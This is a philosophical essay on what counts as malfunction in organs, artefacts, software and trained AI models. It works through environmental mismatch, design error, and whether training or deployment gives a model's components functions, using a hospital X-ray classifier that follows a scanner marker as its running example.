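A broken heart and healthy lungs without air both fail to perform their proximal functions, so this failure alone cannot distinguish them. Fagerberg defines dysfunction as a part's failure or inability to perform its proximal function, and she accepts that a mismatch with the environment can be the current cause of a dysfunction. On that definition, lungs are dysfunctional while they have no air and recover when it returns. In earlier work, Garson avoided this result by requiring that the reason for the failure lie in the part's own makeup. Under that requirement, an unplugged toaster is not dysfunctional, because it fails to make toast only for lack of power and does not need repair.

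In their joint paper, Fagerberg and Garson instead hold that a part's environment can never cause it to fail to perform its function. One way to defend this is to include the conditions a part needs in the description of its function. Fagerberg describes the function of the female reproductive system as developing a fetus when an egg is fertilised, so the system does not fail when there is no fertilised egg. But one could equally say that the function of lungs is to take up oxygen when there is air. Healthy lungs in an airless room would then not be failing either, and the category of fuel failure would disappear. If a malfunction requires something wrong with the part itself, the lungs are not malfunctioning under either description of their function.

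A mismatch can cause a malfunction that outlasts it. When a fish is out of water, its brain soon stops working for lack of oxygen, which is a fuel failure. Over time the lack of oxygen damages the brain tissue, and the fish remains impaired even if someone puts it back in the water. Returning the fish to water can reveal whether its brain is damaged now, but not whether the damage began with a mismatch.

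Signal failures can cause lasting damage too. An overactive thyroid produces too much of a hormone that makes the heart beat faster. The heart responds as it should, but prolonged strain may lead to heart failure.

As the thyroid example suggests, an organ's environment includes the rest of the body. Fagerberg also describes an overactive vagus nerve, which slows the heart too much. Slowing down in response to this nerve is one of the heart's functions, so the heart is working properly while the nerve is not. We therefore have to specify which part we are asking about before we can call a failure a malfunction or a mismatch.

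### Is the misled gosling defective?

Wakefield thinks something in a wrongly imprinted gosling is dysfunctional. In his version, the gosling imprints on a porcupine and would keep looking for it even if someone put the gosling next to its mother. The unusual environment mattered only at hatching, but its effect has stayed in the gosling's brain, as the damage stayed in the fish's.

Fagerberg and Garson ask which part of a gosling that has imprinted on a porcupine is supposed to be dysfunctional. It cannot be the imprinting mechanism, which would have picked the mother if she had appeared first. The other main candidate is the image of the porcupine that the mechanism stored in the brain. They suggest that this image gets its function from the mechanism that made it, just as a photograph gets its function from the camera. The image's function would then be to make the gosling follow the porcupine,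 which it does. Saying that the image also has the more distant function of making the gosling follow its mother seems to imply that goslings can follow their mothers by following porcupines.

They borrow the idea of a derived function from Millikan, but her theory also supports a different answer. Cofnas uses it to separate what a learned structure is adapted to do in a particular case from the constant purpose for which selection favoured the mechanism behind it. A jackdaw raised by a human will court humans when it matures. This behaviour does what it is adapted to do in that bird's case, but it fails to serve its constant purpose, which is to bring about mating with another jackdaw. Cofnas counts this as a mismatch because a change in the bird's environment caused it.

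Philosophers who share Millikan's framework can disagree about whether a learned structure is failing, even when they agree that the mechanism that produced it works properly. Fagerberg and Garson say they have no settled view about the function of the gosling's image. Their argument shows that the imprinting mechanism is not malfunctioning, but Wakefield is still right that the gosling now behaves badly even in its normal environment.

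### Four ways of going wrong

Matthewson and Griffiths (2017), in *Biological Criteria of Disease*, argue that biologists recognise more ways for things to go wrong than philosophers of medicine had allowed for. They describe four, which Veit sets out with their examples:

- **Mechanism failure.** Mice of one strain have faulty receptors for leptin, a hormone that helps control hunger, and become obese.
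- **An abNormal environment.** Male glow-worms find females by their light. In towns, artificial light makes the females hard to find, although the males' mate-finding mechanism is intact. The odd spelling refers to Millikan's Normal conditions.
- **An inhospitable environment.** A monkey flower on poor ground flowers early and produces few seeds. Such ground is nothing new for the species, and the plant is responding as well as it can.
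- **Heuristic failure.** When a water flea meets many predators, her offspring grow defensive spikes. If few predators are around later, the offspring have paid for protection they don't need.

Matthewson and Griffiths give carbon monoxide poisoning as a human example of an abNormal environment. Their possible example of heuristic failure is the Dutch famine of 1944 to 1945. Many children conceived during the famine later developed obesity, diabetes or heart disease, perhaps because their bodies had prepared for a scarcity that then ended.

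A heuristic failure resembles a signal failure, but it can happen without any mismatch. Suppose the number of predators a mother meets correctly predicts her offspring's environment nine times out of ten. One time in ten, the offspring's response will be wrong for its environment, even where the response evolved and is beneficial on average.

The philosopher Peter Schwartz objects that things can go wrong for an organism when nothing is wrong with the organism itself, and that only mechanism failure can count as disease. Veit defends the broader list by arguing that biologists make all four kinds of judgement. That may justify the list as an account of how organisms can do badly, but Schwartz's distinction is what matters for deciding whether a part is broken.

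Fagerberg and Garson similarly argue that the glow-worm's eyes are performing their proximal function, so its failure to find a mate is a mismatch and not a disease. They compare the glow-worm to a passenger watching a frightening film on a plane. Fear normally helps people escape danger, which the passenger cannot do, but the passenger is not ill. They read Matthewson and Griffiths as treating all four cases as kinds of dysfunction, though they admit that the text is ambiguous.

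Fagerberg also argues that earlier accounts of mismatch, including those of Cofnas and of Matthewson and Griffiths, are imprecise because they are not based on the distinction between proximal functions and more distant effects. Carbon monoxide poisoning and the glow-worm's trouble, for example, both involve abNormal environments. Carbon monoxide keeps oxygen from the tissues that need it, which looks like a fuel failure, whereas the glow-worm's eyes still respond to light as they should. Calling an environment abNormal therefore does not show whether the affected part can still perform its function.

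Fagerberg's two categories, fuel failure and signal failure, have trouble with at least one well-known case. Most peppered moths in England were once pale with black spots, which hid them against lichen on tree trunks. In the mid-1800s, factory pollution killed the lichen and exposed dark bark, and the pale moths lost their camouflage. This is not a signal failure, because the wings' colour does not respond to any input. It is a fuel failure only if the colour's proximal function is concealment, with the lichen as "fuel". If the function is instead to reflect light in a certain way, the wings still perform it. The moths do fit Fagerberg's general description of a mismatch, in which a difference between the present and ancestral environments interferes with a trait's functioning.

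### When does a changed environment become normal?

Kingma's main objection to Boorse is that his theory would count some organs as normal even when a harmful situation has impaired them. Healthy organs work differently in different situations. A heart rate that is right for sleep, for example, would be much too low for a sprint. Boorse therefore has to compare an organ with what is typical in its situation. But a paracetamol overdose is also a situation, and very low liver function is typical of people who have taken one, so their livers would count as normal.

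Boorse could reply that overdoses are not a typical situation for the species. But *Health and environment from adaptation to adaptivity* points out that the same problem arises with malaria, whose parasite was part of the environment in which humans evolved.

Selected-effects theorists can deal with these cases more easily. Selection favoured livers because they filtered blood, so a liver that stops working after an overdose is failing to perform its function, however typical that failure is. Normal conditions are those that help to explain how organs did what selection favoured. Malaria parasites are not among them, though malaria may have been common in the human past, because they do not help to explain how livers filter blood. As with the fish, whether the poisoned liver is broken may depend on the stage of the overdose, which begins as a harmful change in the liver's chemical environment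 and can end by killing liver cells.

Boorse's account also has trouble when a harmful condition spreads to everyone. Matthewson and Griffiths give the example of lice, which on his account would not count as a disease if nearly everyone had them for generations. Schwartz is willing to accept that a universal epidemic might set a new norm of health if it lasted long enough. Veit finds this implausible because biologists would still regard the whole population as infested with parasites.

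Boorse uses moths to raise a similar problem for the selected-effects account. If tree trunks stay black, selection no longer favours pale wings for camouflage. At some point camouflage must stop being the function of pale colouring, but Boorse sees no principled way to say how long that takes.

Griffiths and Matthewson reply that functions change gradually, as is normal in biology. They add an example of change across space. At the frontier of the cane toad's invasion of Australia, selection favours large toads that hop fast in one direction and have weaker immune systems. Behind the frontier, selection works against these toads. There is no exact line at which a weak immune system becomes a dysfunction. Doctors already work with boundaries of this kind, such as the blood-sugar level at which they diagnose diabetes.

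This is a good reply to the demand for a date, because we can tell that a pale moth in a newly blackened wood is a sound moth in the wrong environment without knowing the exact generation in which pale wings lose their function. Cofnas says that an environment can also remain novel indefinitely if it keeps changing in ways that disrupt a species' functions.

Suppose, though, that the bark stays dark and selection favours dark wings for many generations. If we treat wing colour as a single trait, its function in that wood would now be to hide moths against dark bark. A pale wing cannot do this even in the environment that now counts as Normal, so it would arguably be defective, although it is no different from the earlier pale wings that were only in the wrong environment.

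## Can software malfunction at all, and does use in the wrong conditions count?

Philosophers of technology tend to define malfunction in artefacts, things that people make for a purpose, partly by what the makers intended. Biologists have to work out an organ's function from its history or its role in the body, but the makers of a thermometer can usually say what it is for and where to hang it. Several of the philosophers' definitions exclude failures caused by using an artefact in the wrong conditions. In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) argue that software cannot malfunction at all in the strict sense, because whatever goes wrong with it comes from its design. If their argument is right and also applies to trained models, no out-of-distribution failure is a malfunction of the model.

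### What Baker requires of the user and the conditions

Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, counts an event as a malfunction of an artefact if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. The artefact fails to perform its intended function, and that function is physically possible to perform.
2. The failure occurs when a competent operator tries to use the artefact for that function, under conditions for which its makers designed it.

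The first condition excludes magic. If someone makes an amulet to harm her enemies and they stay healthy, the amulet has not malfunctioned, because no amulet could harm them. Likewise, a model that its makers sold for telling fortunes from photographs of palms would not be malfunctioning when its predictions failed.

The second condition excludes failures caused by the user or the surroundings. A computer is not malfunctioning if a two-year-old cannot get it to do anything. The same is true of healthy lungs in an airless room, and of a car that won't start because its tank is empty, since nobody designs cars to run without fuel.

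Baker does count failures of design as malfunctions. Her examples include Pinto cars whose fuel tanks exploded on impact and keys made of metal that is too soft.

The Pinto helps to interpret Baker's phrase "conditions for which its makers designed it", which is hard to apply to trained models. The phrase could mean the conditions the makers had in mind or the conditions their design can cope with. On the second reading, bad design could never cause a malfunction, because whatever the design could not cope with would fall outside its conditions, so Baker must mean the first. The classifier that followed a scanner's marker did no better than guessing in a new hospital. If its makers built it for hospitals in general, it malfunctions there, even though all its training images came from elsewhere, but it doesn't if they built it only for the training hospital.

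Baker defines malfunctions as events, so a defect that has not yet caused a failure does not count as one. *Malfunctioning Artifacts* (Toyoshima and Jansen, 2025) describes Jansen's earlier distinction between having a malfunction and malfunctioning. A car with a fuel-soaked ignition plug has a malfunction even when nobody wants to drive it, because it would not start if someone tried. It is malfunctioning only once someone tries to start it and fails. Jansen ties each function to a situation. A car chained to a block of concrete has no malfunction, because no car has the function of driving while chained up. By the same reasoning, if the classifier's function is to diagnose patients in any hospital, it already has a malfunction in the first one, though nobody there is likely to notice.

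### Use plans and improper use

*Developing Plans of Use* (Vermaas and Houkes, 2003) starts from what people do with artefacts. It defines a use plan as a series of actions, including some handling of the artefact, by which a user can reach a goal. To dry your hair with a blow-dryer, you plug it in, switch it on, move it so that warm air flows over your hair, and switch it off. A rational user believes that the circumstances support the plan (there is electricity) and that they have the skill to carry it out. Designers devise such plans and communicate them through manuals, training, advertisements or the shape of the product. An artefact's functions are the physical capacities that people believe help the plan to succeed, such as the dryer's capacity to blow warm air but not its capacity to make noise.

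Use is proper if it follows the designer's plan, and rational if it is a sensible way to reach the user's goal. One of the two philosophers used a blow-dryer's noise to soothe a baby, which was rational but improper. Using one to dry your hair in the shower is neither rational nor proper. Proper use can also be irrational, because the designer's plan may be worse than the designer thinks.

A failure during improper use does not show that the artefact was defective. Houkes (2008), in *Designing is the Construction of Use Plans*, imagines a driver who replaces her old car with one that is identical except for a catalytic converter. She keeps using leaded petrol, which clogs the converter, and the car runs badly. The dealer can answer that she used it incorrectly, because the plan for the new car called for unleaded petrol. Houkes says she is not to blame if she had no way of knowing that. But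 the car is the same whether or not she was warned, so the missing warning affects only who is responsible.

Suppose the classifier's makers tell customers to use it only in hospitals that assign patients to scanners the way the training hospital did. A hospital that ignores this is using the model improperly. If the instructions allow any hospital, one that assigns patients differently is still following the plan for use, and the plan is bad. The makers could then retrain the model or send out stricter instructions. Vermaas and Houkes would count stricter instructions as a kind of redesign, even though the model's parameters stay the same. Once those instructions are in force, the same wrong diagnoses in the same hospital would result from improper use.

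This is awkward if a malfunction is supposed to be something wrong with the artefact itself. Houkes and Vermaas (2010) acknowledge in *Malfunctioning* that their explanation of malfunction relies more on their theory of using and designing than on their theory of functions. In 2003 they doubted whether their analysis suited software, whose designers may pay far less attention to plans of use. That may be true of a word processor, but doctors cannot use a medical classifier safely without knowing which patients and machines it suits.

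### Is a malfunctioning corkscrew still a corkscrew?

In *A new logic of technical malfunction*, Jespersen and Carrara (2013) ask whether a corkscrew that cannot uncork bottles is still a corkscrew. They argue that the answer depends on how "malfunctioning" modifies the noun. A malfunctioning corkscrew is still a corkscrew if the word is subsective, like "skilful" in "skilful surgeon", but not if it is privative, like "fake" in "fake gun". On both readings, the object lacks the capacity to work as a corkscrew.

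People usually treat "malfunctioning" as subsective, meaning that a malfunctioning phone is still a phone. Houkes and Vermaas (2010), in *Technical Functions*, require any theory of artefacts to allow for things that have a proper function but malfunction. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, gives the example of a practical joker who removes the microphone from someone's phone. The owner can still say that the phone is for conversations, because it would have worked without the joke. But few people would still call a television a television after someone had smashed it to pieces with a jackhammer. Baker thinks there is no sharp line between a broken hammer and something that is not a hammer.

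Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise the hospital an X-ray came from. It can be described as either a malfunctioning pneumonia detector or a good hospital detector that people mistook for a pneumonia detector. Toyoshima and Jansen point out that such choices depend at least partly on how we define the kind of thing we are describing. The classifier is a pneumonia detector if that means any model built to detect pneumonia, but not if it means a model that responds to signs of pneumonia.

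### The argument that software cannot malfunction

Floridi and colleagues divide malfunctions into two kinds. An artefact *dysfunctions* if it performs its function less reliably or less well than people can justifiably expect, like a starter motor with a few missing teeth that sometimes fails to start the car. It *misfunctions* if using it has avoidable bad side effects, like a camera that takes good pictures but overheats and may burn the photographer. The cleaning robot that Amodei and colleagues describe would misfunction if it cleaned an office floor well but damaged it with factory chemicals, if comparable robots could avoid the damage.

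The argument also relies on a distinction between a type and its tokens. A model of starter motor is a type, and the individual motors are its tokens. For software, the type is the program and the tokens are the copies on people's computers. The case against dysfunction has four premises:

1. A token dysfunctions only if it performs its function less reliably or less well than people can justifiably expect of tokens of its type.
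2. All copies of a program contain the same instructions, so they perform equally well on sound hardware.
3. If one copy does worse than the others, the fault lies in something else, such as the computer that runs it.
4. If all the copies do badly, the fault lies in the design they share.

So no copy dysfunctions, and what people call a malfunctioning program is really a program with a design error.

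To illustrate the fourth premise, Floridi and colleagues imagine a programmer who means to write a program that multiplies two numbers but writes one that adds them. Every copy adds perfectly. They argue that, strictly, we should judge the copies by the program as written, so the mistake is the programmer's and no copy is malfunctioning. They take the same view of a badly designed ballpoint that writes very poorly on most kinds of paper, because each pen works as well as anyone can expect of that type.

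Floridi and colleagues argue that single copies of a program cannot misfunction either, because there are no normal copies to compare them with. In 2008, an update to the online game EVE Online used a file called boot.ini, which had the same name as a file the operating system needed to start up, and several thousand computers failed to start. Every copy of the update had the same error, so Floridi and colleagues attribute it to the design. They argue that a whole program can misfunction, but only in comparison with a real or possible program of the same general kind that lacks the side effect. Even then, they doubt that this is a genuine malfunction.

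The update's error depended on its surroundings, since it would presumably have done no such harm on an operating system without a file of that name. But its makers meant it to run on the players' computers. Floridi and colleagues treat failure in unintended conditions differently. In their view, if a missile's makers designed it for slow aircraft, its inability to hit a modern jet is irrelevant to whether it is working properly.

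### How strong is the argument?

The third premise is doubtful. Suppose a faulty connection changes a few digits in one copy of a program during a download. The damaged copy will go wrong even on a sound computer, so it is hard to blame the hardware that runs it. Floridi and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a scratched disc corrupts an instruction, and accept that it is debatable whether physical damage to stored instructions counts as a software malfunction.

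They could answer that a file with different instructions is no longer a copy of the program, which amounts to the privative reading. But by that standard a starter motor with missing teeth would no longer be a starter motor, and nothing could ever dysfunction. The answer works only if a program, unlike a motor, must stay exactly the same to remain what it is. There is some case for this, since a program is a sequence of instructions and changing one gives a different sequence.

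A larger problem is the choice of type. To explain how a program can misfunction, Floridi and colleagues treat it as a token of a wider type, such as word processors. They also allow that if every camera of one model failed to take pictures, we could call that model dysfunctional compared with cameras in general. By the same reasoning, the program that adds is a dysfunctional member of the type "programs for multiplying two numbers". Their conclusion then holds only when we compare copies of one program with each other, which is unsurprising because the copies are identical.

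On Baker's definition, the adding program malfunctions because it fails at its intended function when a competent person uses it as its makers intended. We can tell this without comparing it with anything. Baker could agree with Floridi and colleagues on every fact of this case, including that the programmer made the mistake, but they would disagree about whether a mistake in the design is also something wrong with the product. Baker's usage suits someone deciding whether to rely on the program, because the program needs changing whoever is at fault, while Floridi and colleagues' usage suits a customer who wonders whether a fresh copy would work better.

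### Models whose rules nobody wrote

At first, the argument seems to fit trained models even better than it fits ordinary programs. Every copy of the X-ray classifier has the same parameters and relies on the marker in the same way, so installing a fresh copy in the new hospital would not help. The makers chose the images, and training found the best rule for those images. If that rule works badly in the new hospital, either the makers chose the wrong images or someone used the classifier in the wrong hospital. Like the adding program, the classifier perfectly performs a task other than the one people wanted.

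The adding program, though, contains a plus sign that the programmer typed, and anyone who compares that line with the specification can see the mistake. The classifier's makers never wrote a rule about markers. As *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) explains, neural networks suit problems that engineers cannot specify in detail, and the intended behaviour is only implicit in the data and training. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) adds that engineers judge a learned component by how well it fits a problem, because they have no specification for checking whether each output is correct. If nobody designed the rule, it seems odd to call it a design error. The makers' choices may all have been reasonable, and only what the model learned is plainly wrong.

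This objection is weaker than it seems. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* also warns against treating ordinary software and learned models as opposite extremes, since engineers do know some things about how a model should behave. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) recommends partial specifications, which state conditions that any correct model must meet. One implicit condition is that a model should not return "not a number", the value computers give for an undefined result. The AI company DeepMind (2019) defines a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification, meaning its intended functionality. By this definition, the rule about markers is a bug if the makers intended the model to work in other hospitals, even though nobody wrote the rule.

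Developers treat models as things they can repair. *Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026) describes a study of more than 400 fixes that developers posted publicly. But people also repair programs with design errors, so this practice does not show whether the model or its design is at fault.

Training differs from copying in a way that matters more to the argument. Separate runs of the same training pipeline can produce different models, much as a factory can turn out slightly different motors. Whether a model can dysfunction therefore depends on the type we compare it with:

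| Type | Tokens | Can one token do worse than the others? |
|---|---|---|
| One set of trained parameters | Installed copies | Only if something corrupts the copy or the hardware fails |
| A training pipeline | Models from separate runs | Yes, through chance or an accident during a run |
| Models for a certain task | Every model that people build for it | Yes, including through poor data or design |

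If a model's type is the training pipeline that produced it, the model can dysfunction. The two PolyPythias language models whose training went wrong are defective examples of their type, like the motor with missing teeth. The classifier that follows the 95% marker is more like the ballpoint. It isn't a defective example of its type, because every successful run of its pipeline produces a model that follows the same rule.

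Underspecified pipelines are harder to judge. One training run may produce a model that follows the genuine sign, and another a model that follows the marker. The second model dysfunctions only if people could justifiably expect it to do better in the new hospital. Floridi and colleagues do not fully explain what makes an expectation justified, but someone who had seen only the training hospital's scores would have little basis for expectations about the new one.

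Comparing runs also explains how one of two classifiers with identical parameters could be defective. Suppose the training images come from many hospitals, but a network failure leaves one run with only the original hospital's images. The resulting model relies on the marker, unlike the models from other runs, so it is a bad specimen of its pipeline. The other classifier, deliberately trained on images from one hospital, is a normal specimen of a different pipeline. If a bug in the loading code spoils every run, however, there are no better specimens, and Floridi and colleagues would blame the design of the code.

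We can also compare the classifier with other models for the same task, but the result depends on how we describe the task. The classifier is excellent if the task is to diagnose patients at the training hospital, but poor if the task is to diagnose patients at any hospital. We cannot call it dysfunctional on these grounds until we know which task is its function.

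## What is the function of a trained model, and what gives it one?

A trained model's function might come from its training, from its designers' intentions, or from the purposes of the people who deploy and use it. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) points out that these can all differ. Training rewarded the hospital classifier for matching the diagnoses in one hospital's records. Its makers may have wanted a tool for every hospital, and a doctor elsewhere may use it to decide which patients to see first.

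Much of the philosophical work on this subject comes from a debate about language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. The debate is about whether anything inside such a model represents the world, or only patterns in text. Many philosophers in this debate rely on teleosemantics, a family of theories in which what a state represents depends on its function. On such a theory, a state of a frog's brain represents flies if its function is to carry information about flies. To apply the theory to a trained network, philosophers have to explain how a state inside the network could have a function.

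### Training as selection

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model's internal state can represent something in the world if it meets two conditions: it must carry information about that thing, and it must have the right kind of history. The information can arrive indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read what others say. Language models similarly get information about the world from text written by people who have interacted with it.

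A state's function has to come from a history of selection, which Coelho Mollo and Millière find mainly in fine-tuning. When engineers train a chatbot further to make its answers more accurate, an answer's success depends on facts about the world. A state that helps produce true answers survives this training because of the information it carries, so carrying that information becomes its function. They argue more tentatively that learning to predict text may be enough in some areas, such as board games.

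In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) also hold that training meets the selection condition. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. The researchers then trained a probe, a separate program that reads the network's internal activity, to classify each square as black, white or empty. The probe's error rate was 1.7%.

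A probe might compute the board position from traces of the moves, even if the network itself doesn't represent the position. To rule this out, researchers can alter the activity that seems to represent a square and check whether the network's next move changes accordingly. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that networks trained on board games encode positions in ways that affect their moves. If training kept those states because they helped to predict moves, then tracking the board is their function, and a state stuck on "black" would be malfunctioning.

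The same reasoning applies to the hospital classifier. Some part of it responds to the scanner's marker, and training strengthened that part because the marker agreed with the diagnosis 95% of the time. The part therefore has a function, even if nobody at the company knew the marker existed. The main attraction of the account is that it gives functions to structures nobody designed.

Training usually has several stages, which may favour different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that a penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight, although selection once favoured its ancestors' forelimbs for flying. On theories that base function on recent selection, a feature that first helped a network recognise animals could likewise acquire a new function when engineers retrain the network on X-rays.

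Functions from different training stages might also conflict. Text prediction rewards a language model for repeating a popular myth wherever people usually repeat it, while fine-tuning for accuracy rewards it for correcting the myth. If both stages confer functions, a chatbot that repeats the myth is performing one function and failing at the other. Fagerberg has objected to a broad selection theory because it allows such conflicts. Garson accepts them in *Functions and Populations* (2024). In his example, the brain's reward system evolved to pursue things like food and sex, but within a person's lifetime it can acquire the function of pursuing cocaine.

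Treating training as selection gives no way to distinguish the two identical classifiers, one trained only on a single hospital's images deliberately and the other because of a loading error. They have the same selected functions because the same images shaped their parameters in the same way.

### Does gradient descent select anything?

Natural selection works on many individuals, some of which leave more descendants than others. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts a single set of parameters rather than building rival models and discarding the worse ones.

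Garson extends the selected effects account of function to changes within a lifetime, and his version doesn't require anything to reproduce. For example, an infant may learn that a piercing cry is more likely to attract its father than a softer one, and this reinforcement gives the tendency to cry that way a function.

A theory this broad might also give functions to rocks. Soft rocks on a beach wear away and hard ones remain, but resisting erosion is not the function of a rock's hardness, and a hard rock that erodes has not malfunctioned. Garson first answered that selection requires a population whose members affect each other's chances of lasting, and scattered rocks don't. His critics then described rocks that do, because they smash into each other in a rockfall or a tumbling machine.

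In response, Garson now defines a population as a collection of individuals of the same type that affect each other's prospects because each one's use of a common resource affects the others' ability to use it. Animals around a pool of water meet this condition, but rocks in a tumbler do not. Requiring copying would not be enough. Garson cites an imaginary machine that happens to duplicate smooth ball bearings more often than rough ones, although their smoothness has no function either.

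Garson does not discuss gradient descent. A single training run contains no population of models, because only one model exists at any time. The model's parts are a better candidate for a population, since they arguably compete for a common resource, the error that remains to be corrected.

If the hospital model is trained with the most common loss function for such tasks, each training example changes a parameter in proportion to the gap between the predicted probability and the correct answer. At the start, the model gives every patient a 50% probability of disease, so the gap is always 0.5. The genuine sign is right 80% of the time and wrong 20% of the time, so the average push towards using it is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3.

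If the model learns the marker first and gives it the full weight of 2.94, the gap shrinks to 0.05 for the 95% of patients whose marker is right and grows to 0.95 for the other 5%, for an average of 0.095. The push towards using the sign is then 0.095 × 0.6 = 0.057, about a fifth of what it was. It is weaker because the part that detects the marker has already removed most of the error that would have strengthened a part that detects the sign.

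This looks like competition, but it fits Garson's definition only loosely. The push towards the sign never disappears, so with enough training the sign still reaches its proper weight of 1.39. It is also unclear whether two detectors that may share many parameters count as separate individuals.

Other stages of model-building are more like selection. In one common kind of fine-tuning, people rate several of a model's responses, and training makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely, much as in the infant's trial and error. Engineers also often train several models and keep the one that scores best on held-out data. These models compete for a single place in the product, and a classifier that follows the marker would score higher than one that follows the sign. This can count as selection even though people do the choosing, because Garson accepts that some functions come from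 people selecting artefacts. But human choice matters for teleosemantics, which would be circular if it explained representation by a process that already involved people's thoughts.

A learned detector might also get its function from the training method. Garson describes the philosopher Brandon Conley's proposal that a connection in the brain can derive a function from the mechanism that produced it, if that mechanism's own function is to produce such connections. Engineers copy training methods that produce accurate models, so a method could have the function of producing accurate models, and the detectors it produces could have derived functions. This proposal doesn't require a population inside the network. But the dispute about the wrongly imprinted gosling applies here too, because philosophers who accept derived functions still disagree about whether they are as specific as "follow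 the porcupine" or as general as "follow the mother".

The population objection therefore counts against simply equating training with selection, but not against every selected function in a model. It is most serious for a model that engineers trained once on labelled examples and used without comparing it with other models. On a strict reading of Garson's definition, the parts of such a model may have no selected functions, in which case they cannot malfunction in that sense.

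### Flies or small dark moving things?

Even if training does select, it may be unclear what it selects for. Frogs snap at small dark things that move past them. In a pond these are often flies, but a frog will also snap at a lead pellet that an experimenter flicks past it. Snapping at the pellet is an error if the function of the frog's detector is to detect flies, but not if its function is to detect small dark moving things.

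The frog's evolutionary history doesn't obviously favour either description. Ancestral frogs that snapped at small dark moving things caught flies that way and left more offspring. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that we therefore cannot use natural selection to determine which description is correct. Philosophers call this the indeterminacy problem.

Asking which property made a causal difference does not by itself settle the matter. The question has a clear answer for a toy described by Elliott Sober, another philosopher, which sorts balls by letting the smallest fall through holes. If the smallest balls happen to be green, the toy selects green balls, but it selects them for their size, because their colour makes no difference. In the frog's case both properties made a difference, at different stages. Being small, dark and moving triggered the snap, and being a fly made the snap worthwhile.

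Neander describes the frog's detector by what it responds to most directly, so on her view its function is to detect small dark moving things. Millikan starts from what the rest of the frog needs to benefit from the detector's signal, and concludes that the signal is about food. Their disagreement resembles the one about whether the heart's function is to pump blood or to circulate it.

The classifier's marker detector can be described in the same two ways. During training it responded to the marker, and by doing so it helped the model match the diagnosis. The cases where the marker and the diagnosis disagreed do not settle which description gives the detector's function. For 50 of every 1,000 patients in the training hospital, the marker was wrong, and training penalised the model for following it. This shows that training rewarded the model for matching the diagnosis. But natural selection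 likewise rewarded eating rather than snapping, and Neander still takes the frog's detector to be for detecting small dark moving things.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns that a model's internal states may correspond to one thing in the world only because they correspond to another, which explains the model's behaviour more directly. In the training hospital, the detector's activity corresponds to disease because it corresponds to the marker. An experimenter could test this by erasing the marker from an image and seeing whether the answer changes. This would show what the detector responds to, but not what it is supposed to do. Similarly, getting a frog to snap at a pellet shows what triggers the snap, but not whether the snap was a mistake.

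The labels add another possible function, because the classifier learned from what doctors wrote in the records, not from the disease itself. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) raises a similar problem for language models, arguing that they have serious trouble meeting the selection-history condition. It concludes that the states of a model trained only on text represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects those states towards human beliefs as expressed in texts and annotations.

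Suppose the training hospital's doctors regularly missed the disease in patients under thirty. A classifier that missed the same patients would score better than one that found the disease, so training would favour the mistake. If the classifier's function is to predict what doctors write, it performs that function when it misses the disease in these patients. Cojocariu (2026) makes a related objection in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, arguing that teleosemantics earned its credibility from animals that had to feed and flee and loses its explanatory force for systems selected for "linguistic adequacy". This objection can be weaker for an X-ray model than for a language model, because the X-ray model's makers could take the labels from laboratory tests instead of doctors' opinions. Those labels would track the disease more closely, but they would not settle whether the model's function is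 to detect the disease or the marker.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that a model's states have contents that match no human concept, because its training and standards of success are so unlike ours. If so, "marker" and "disease" might both be poor descriptions of what a detector is for.

### What designers know and intend

Designers' intentions can settle some questions about function that training leaves open. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saying that a trackpad's function is to move the cursor may mean that its designer or user intended it for that. The classifier's makers wanted it to diagnose a disease and may not have known about the marker, so on an intention-based account its function is diagnosis. Intentions can also distinguish the two identical classifiers, because the engineers whose loading code failed had intended their model to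 learn from many hospitals.

But intentions can be vague. A company may set out to build "a model that diagnoses the disease from chest X-rays" without considering whether that includes X-rays from hospitals that assign patients to scanners differently. Its plans then don't determine whether diagnosing patients at the new hospital is part of the model's function.

An engineer who puts a valve in a pump knows what the valve is for, but nobody chose the individual detectors in a trained network. In *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024), the philosopher C. Hurshman argues that the components of opaque networks have no functions that derive from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work. If Hurshman is right, we can appeal to designers' intentions to say that the whole classifier is failing, but not that any part of it is.

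### Deployment functions

The fullest reply to Hurshman comes from *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), which is also the source for this account of Hurshman's argument. It is the abstract of a talk that ESPP's *programme draft* (2026), from the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, lists under Iwan Williams's name. Williams defines functions at two levels:

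- A system has a *deployment function* to do X if people design, deploy or use it to do X.
- A component has a deployment function to do F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F.

A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function, even if its training only rewarded predicting the next word. The components that help it answer correctly then have functions too, whether or not anyone knows about them.

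Williams compares a neural network's components to the minerals in ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. Some of these minerals form tiny plates that resist fractures. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would last in the sea, and the minerals helped it last. Williams concludes that forming the plates was the minerals' function. In the same way, engineers can give a network's components functions without knowing what the components do.

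Williams gives three reasons to prefer deployment functions when we ask what a model's states represent. They set a standard, because a component malfunctions when it does not make its usual contribution to what the system is supposed to do. They allow for error, because a component meant to carry certain information may fail to carry it. Selected functions share these two advantages, but Williams thinks only deployment functions suit what researchers who study the insides of models mostly want to explain, which is how components help with the tasks people use a model for now. Those tasks may differ from the ones it learned in training.

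The concrete example shows that parts of a mechanism can have functions even if its makers don't understand the mechanism. But the Romans would presumably have been pleased to learn about the plates, whereas the classifier's makers would want to remove the marker detector if they found it. In the training hospital, the detector contributes to diagnosis by responding to the marker, so that is its function under Williams's definition. An account based on people's purposes therefore gives a component a function that those people would reject.

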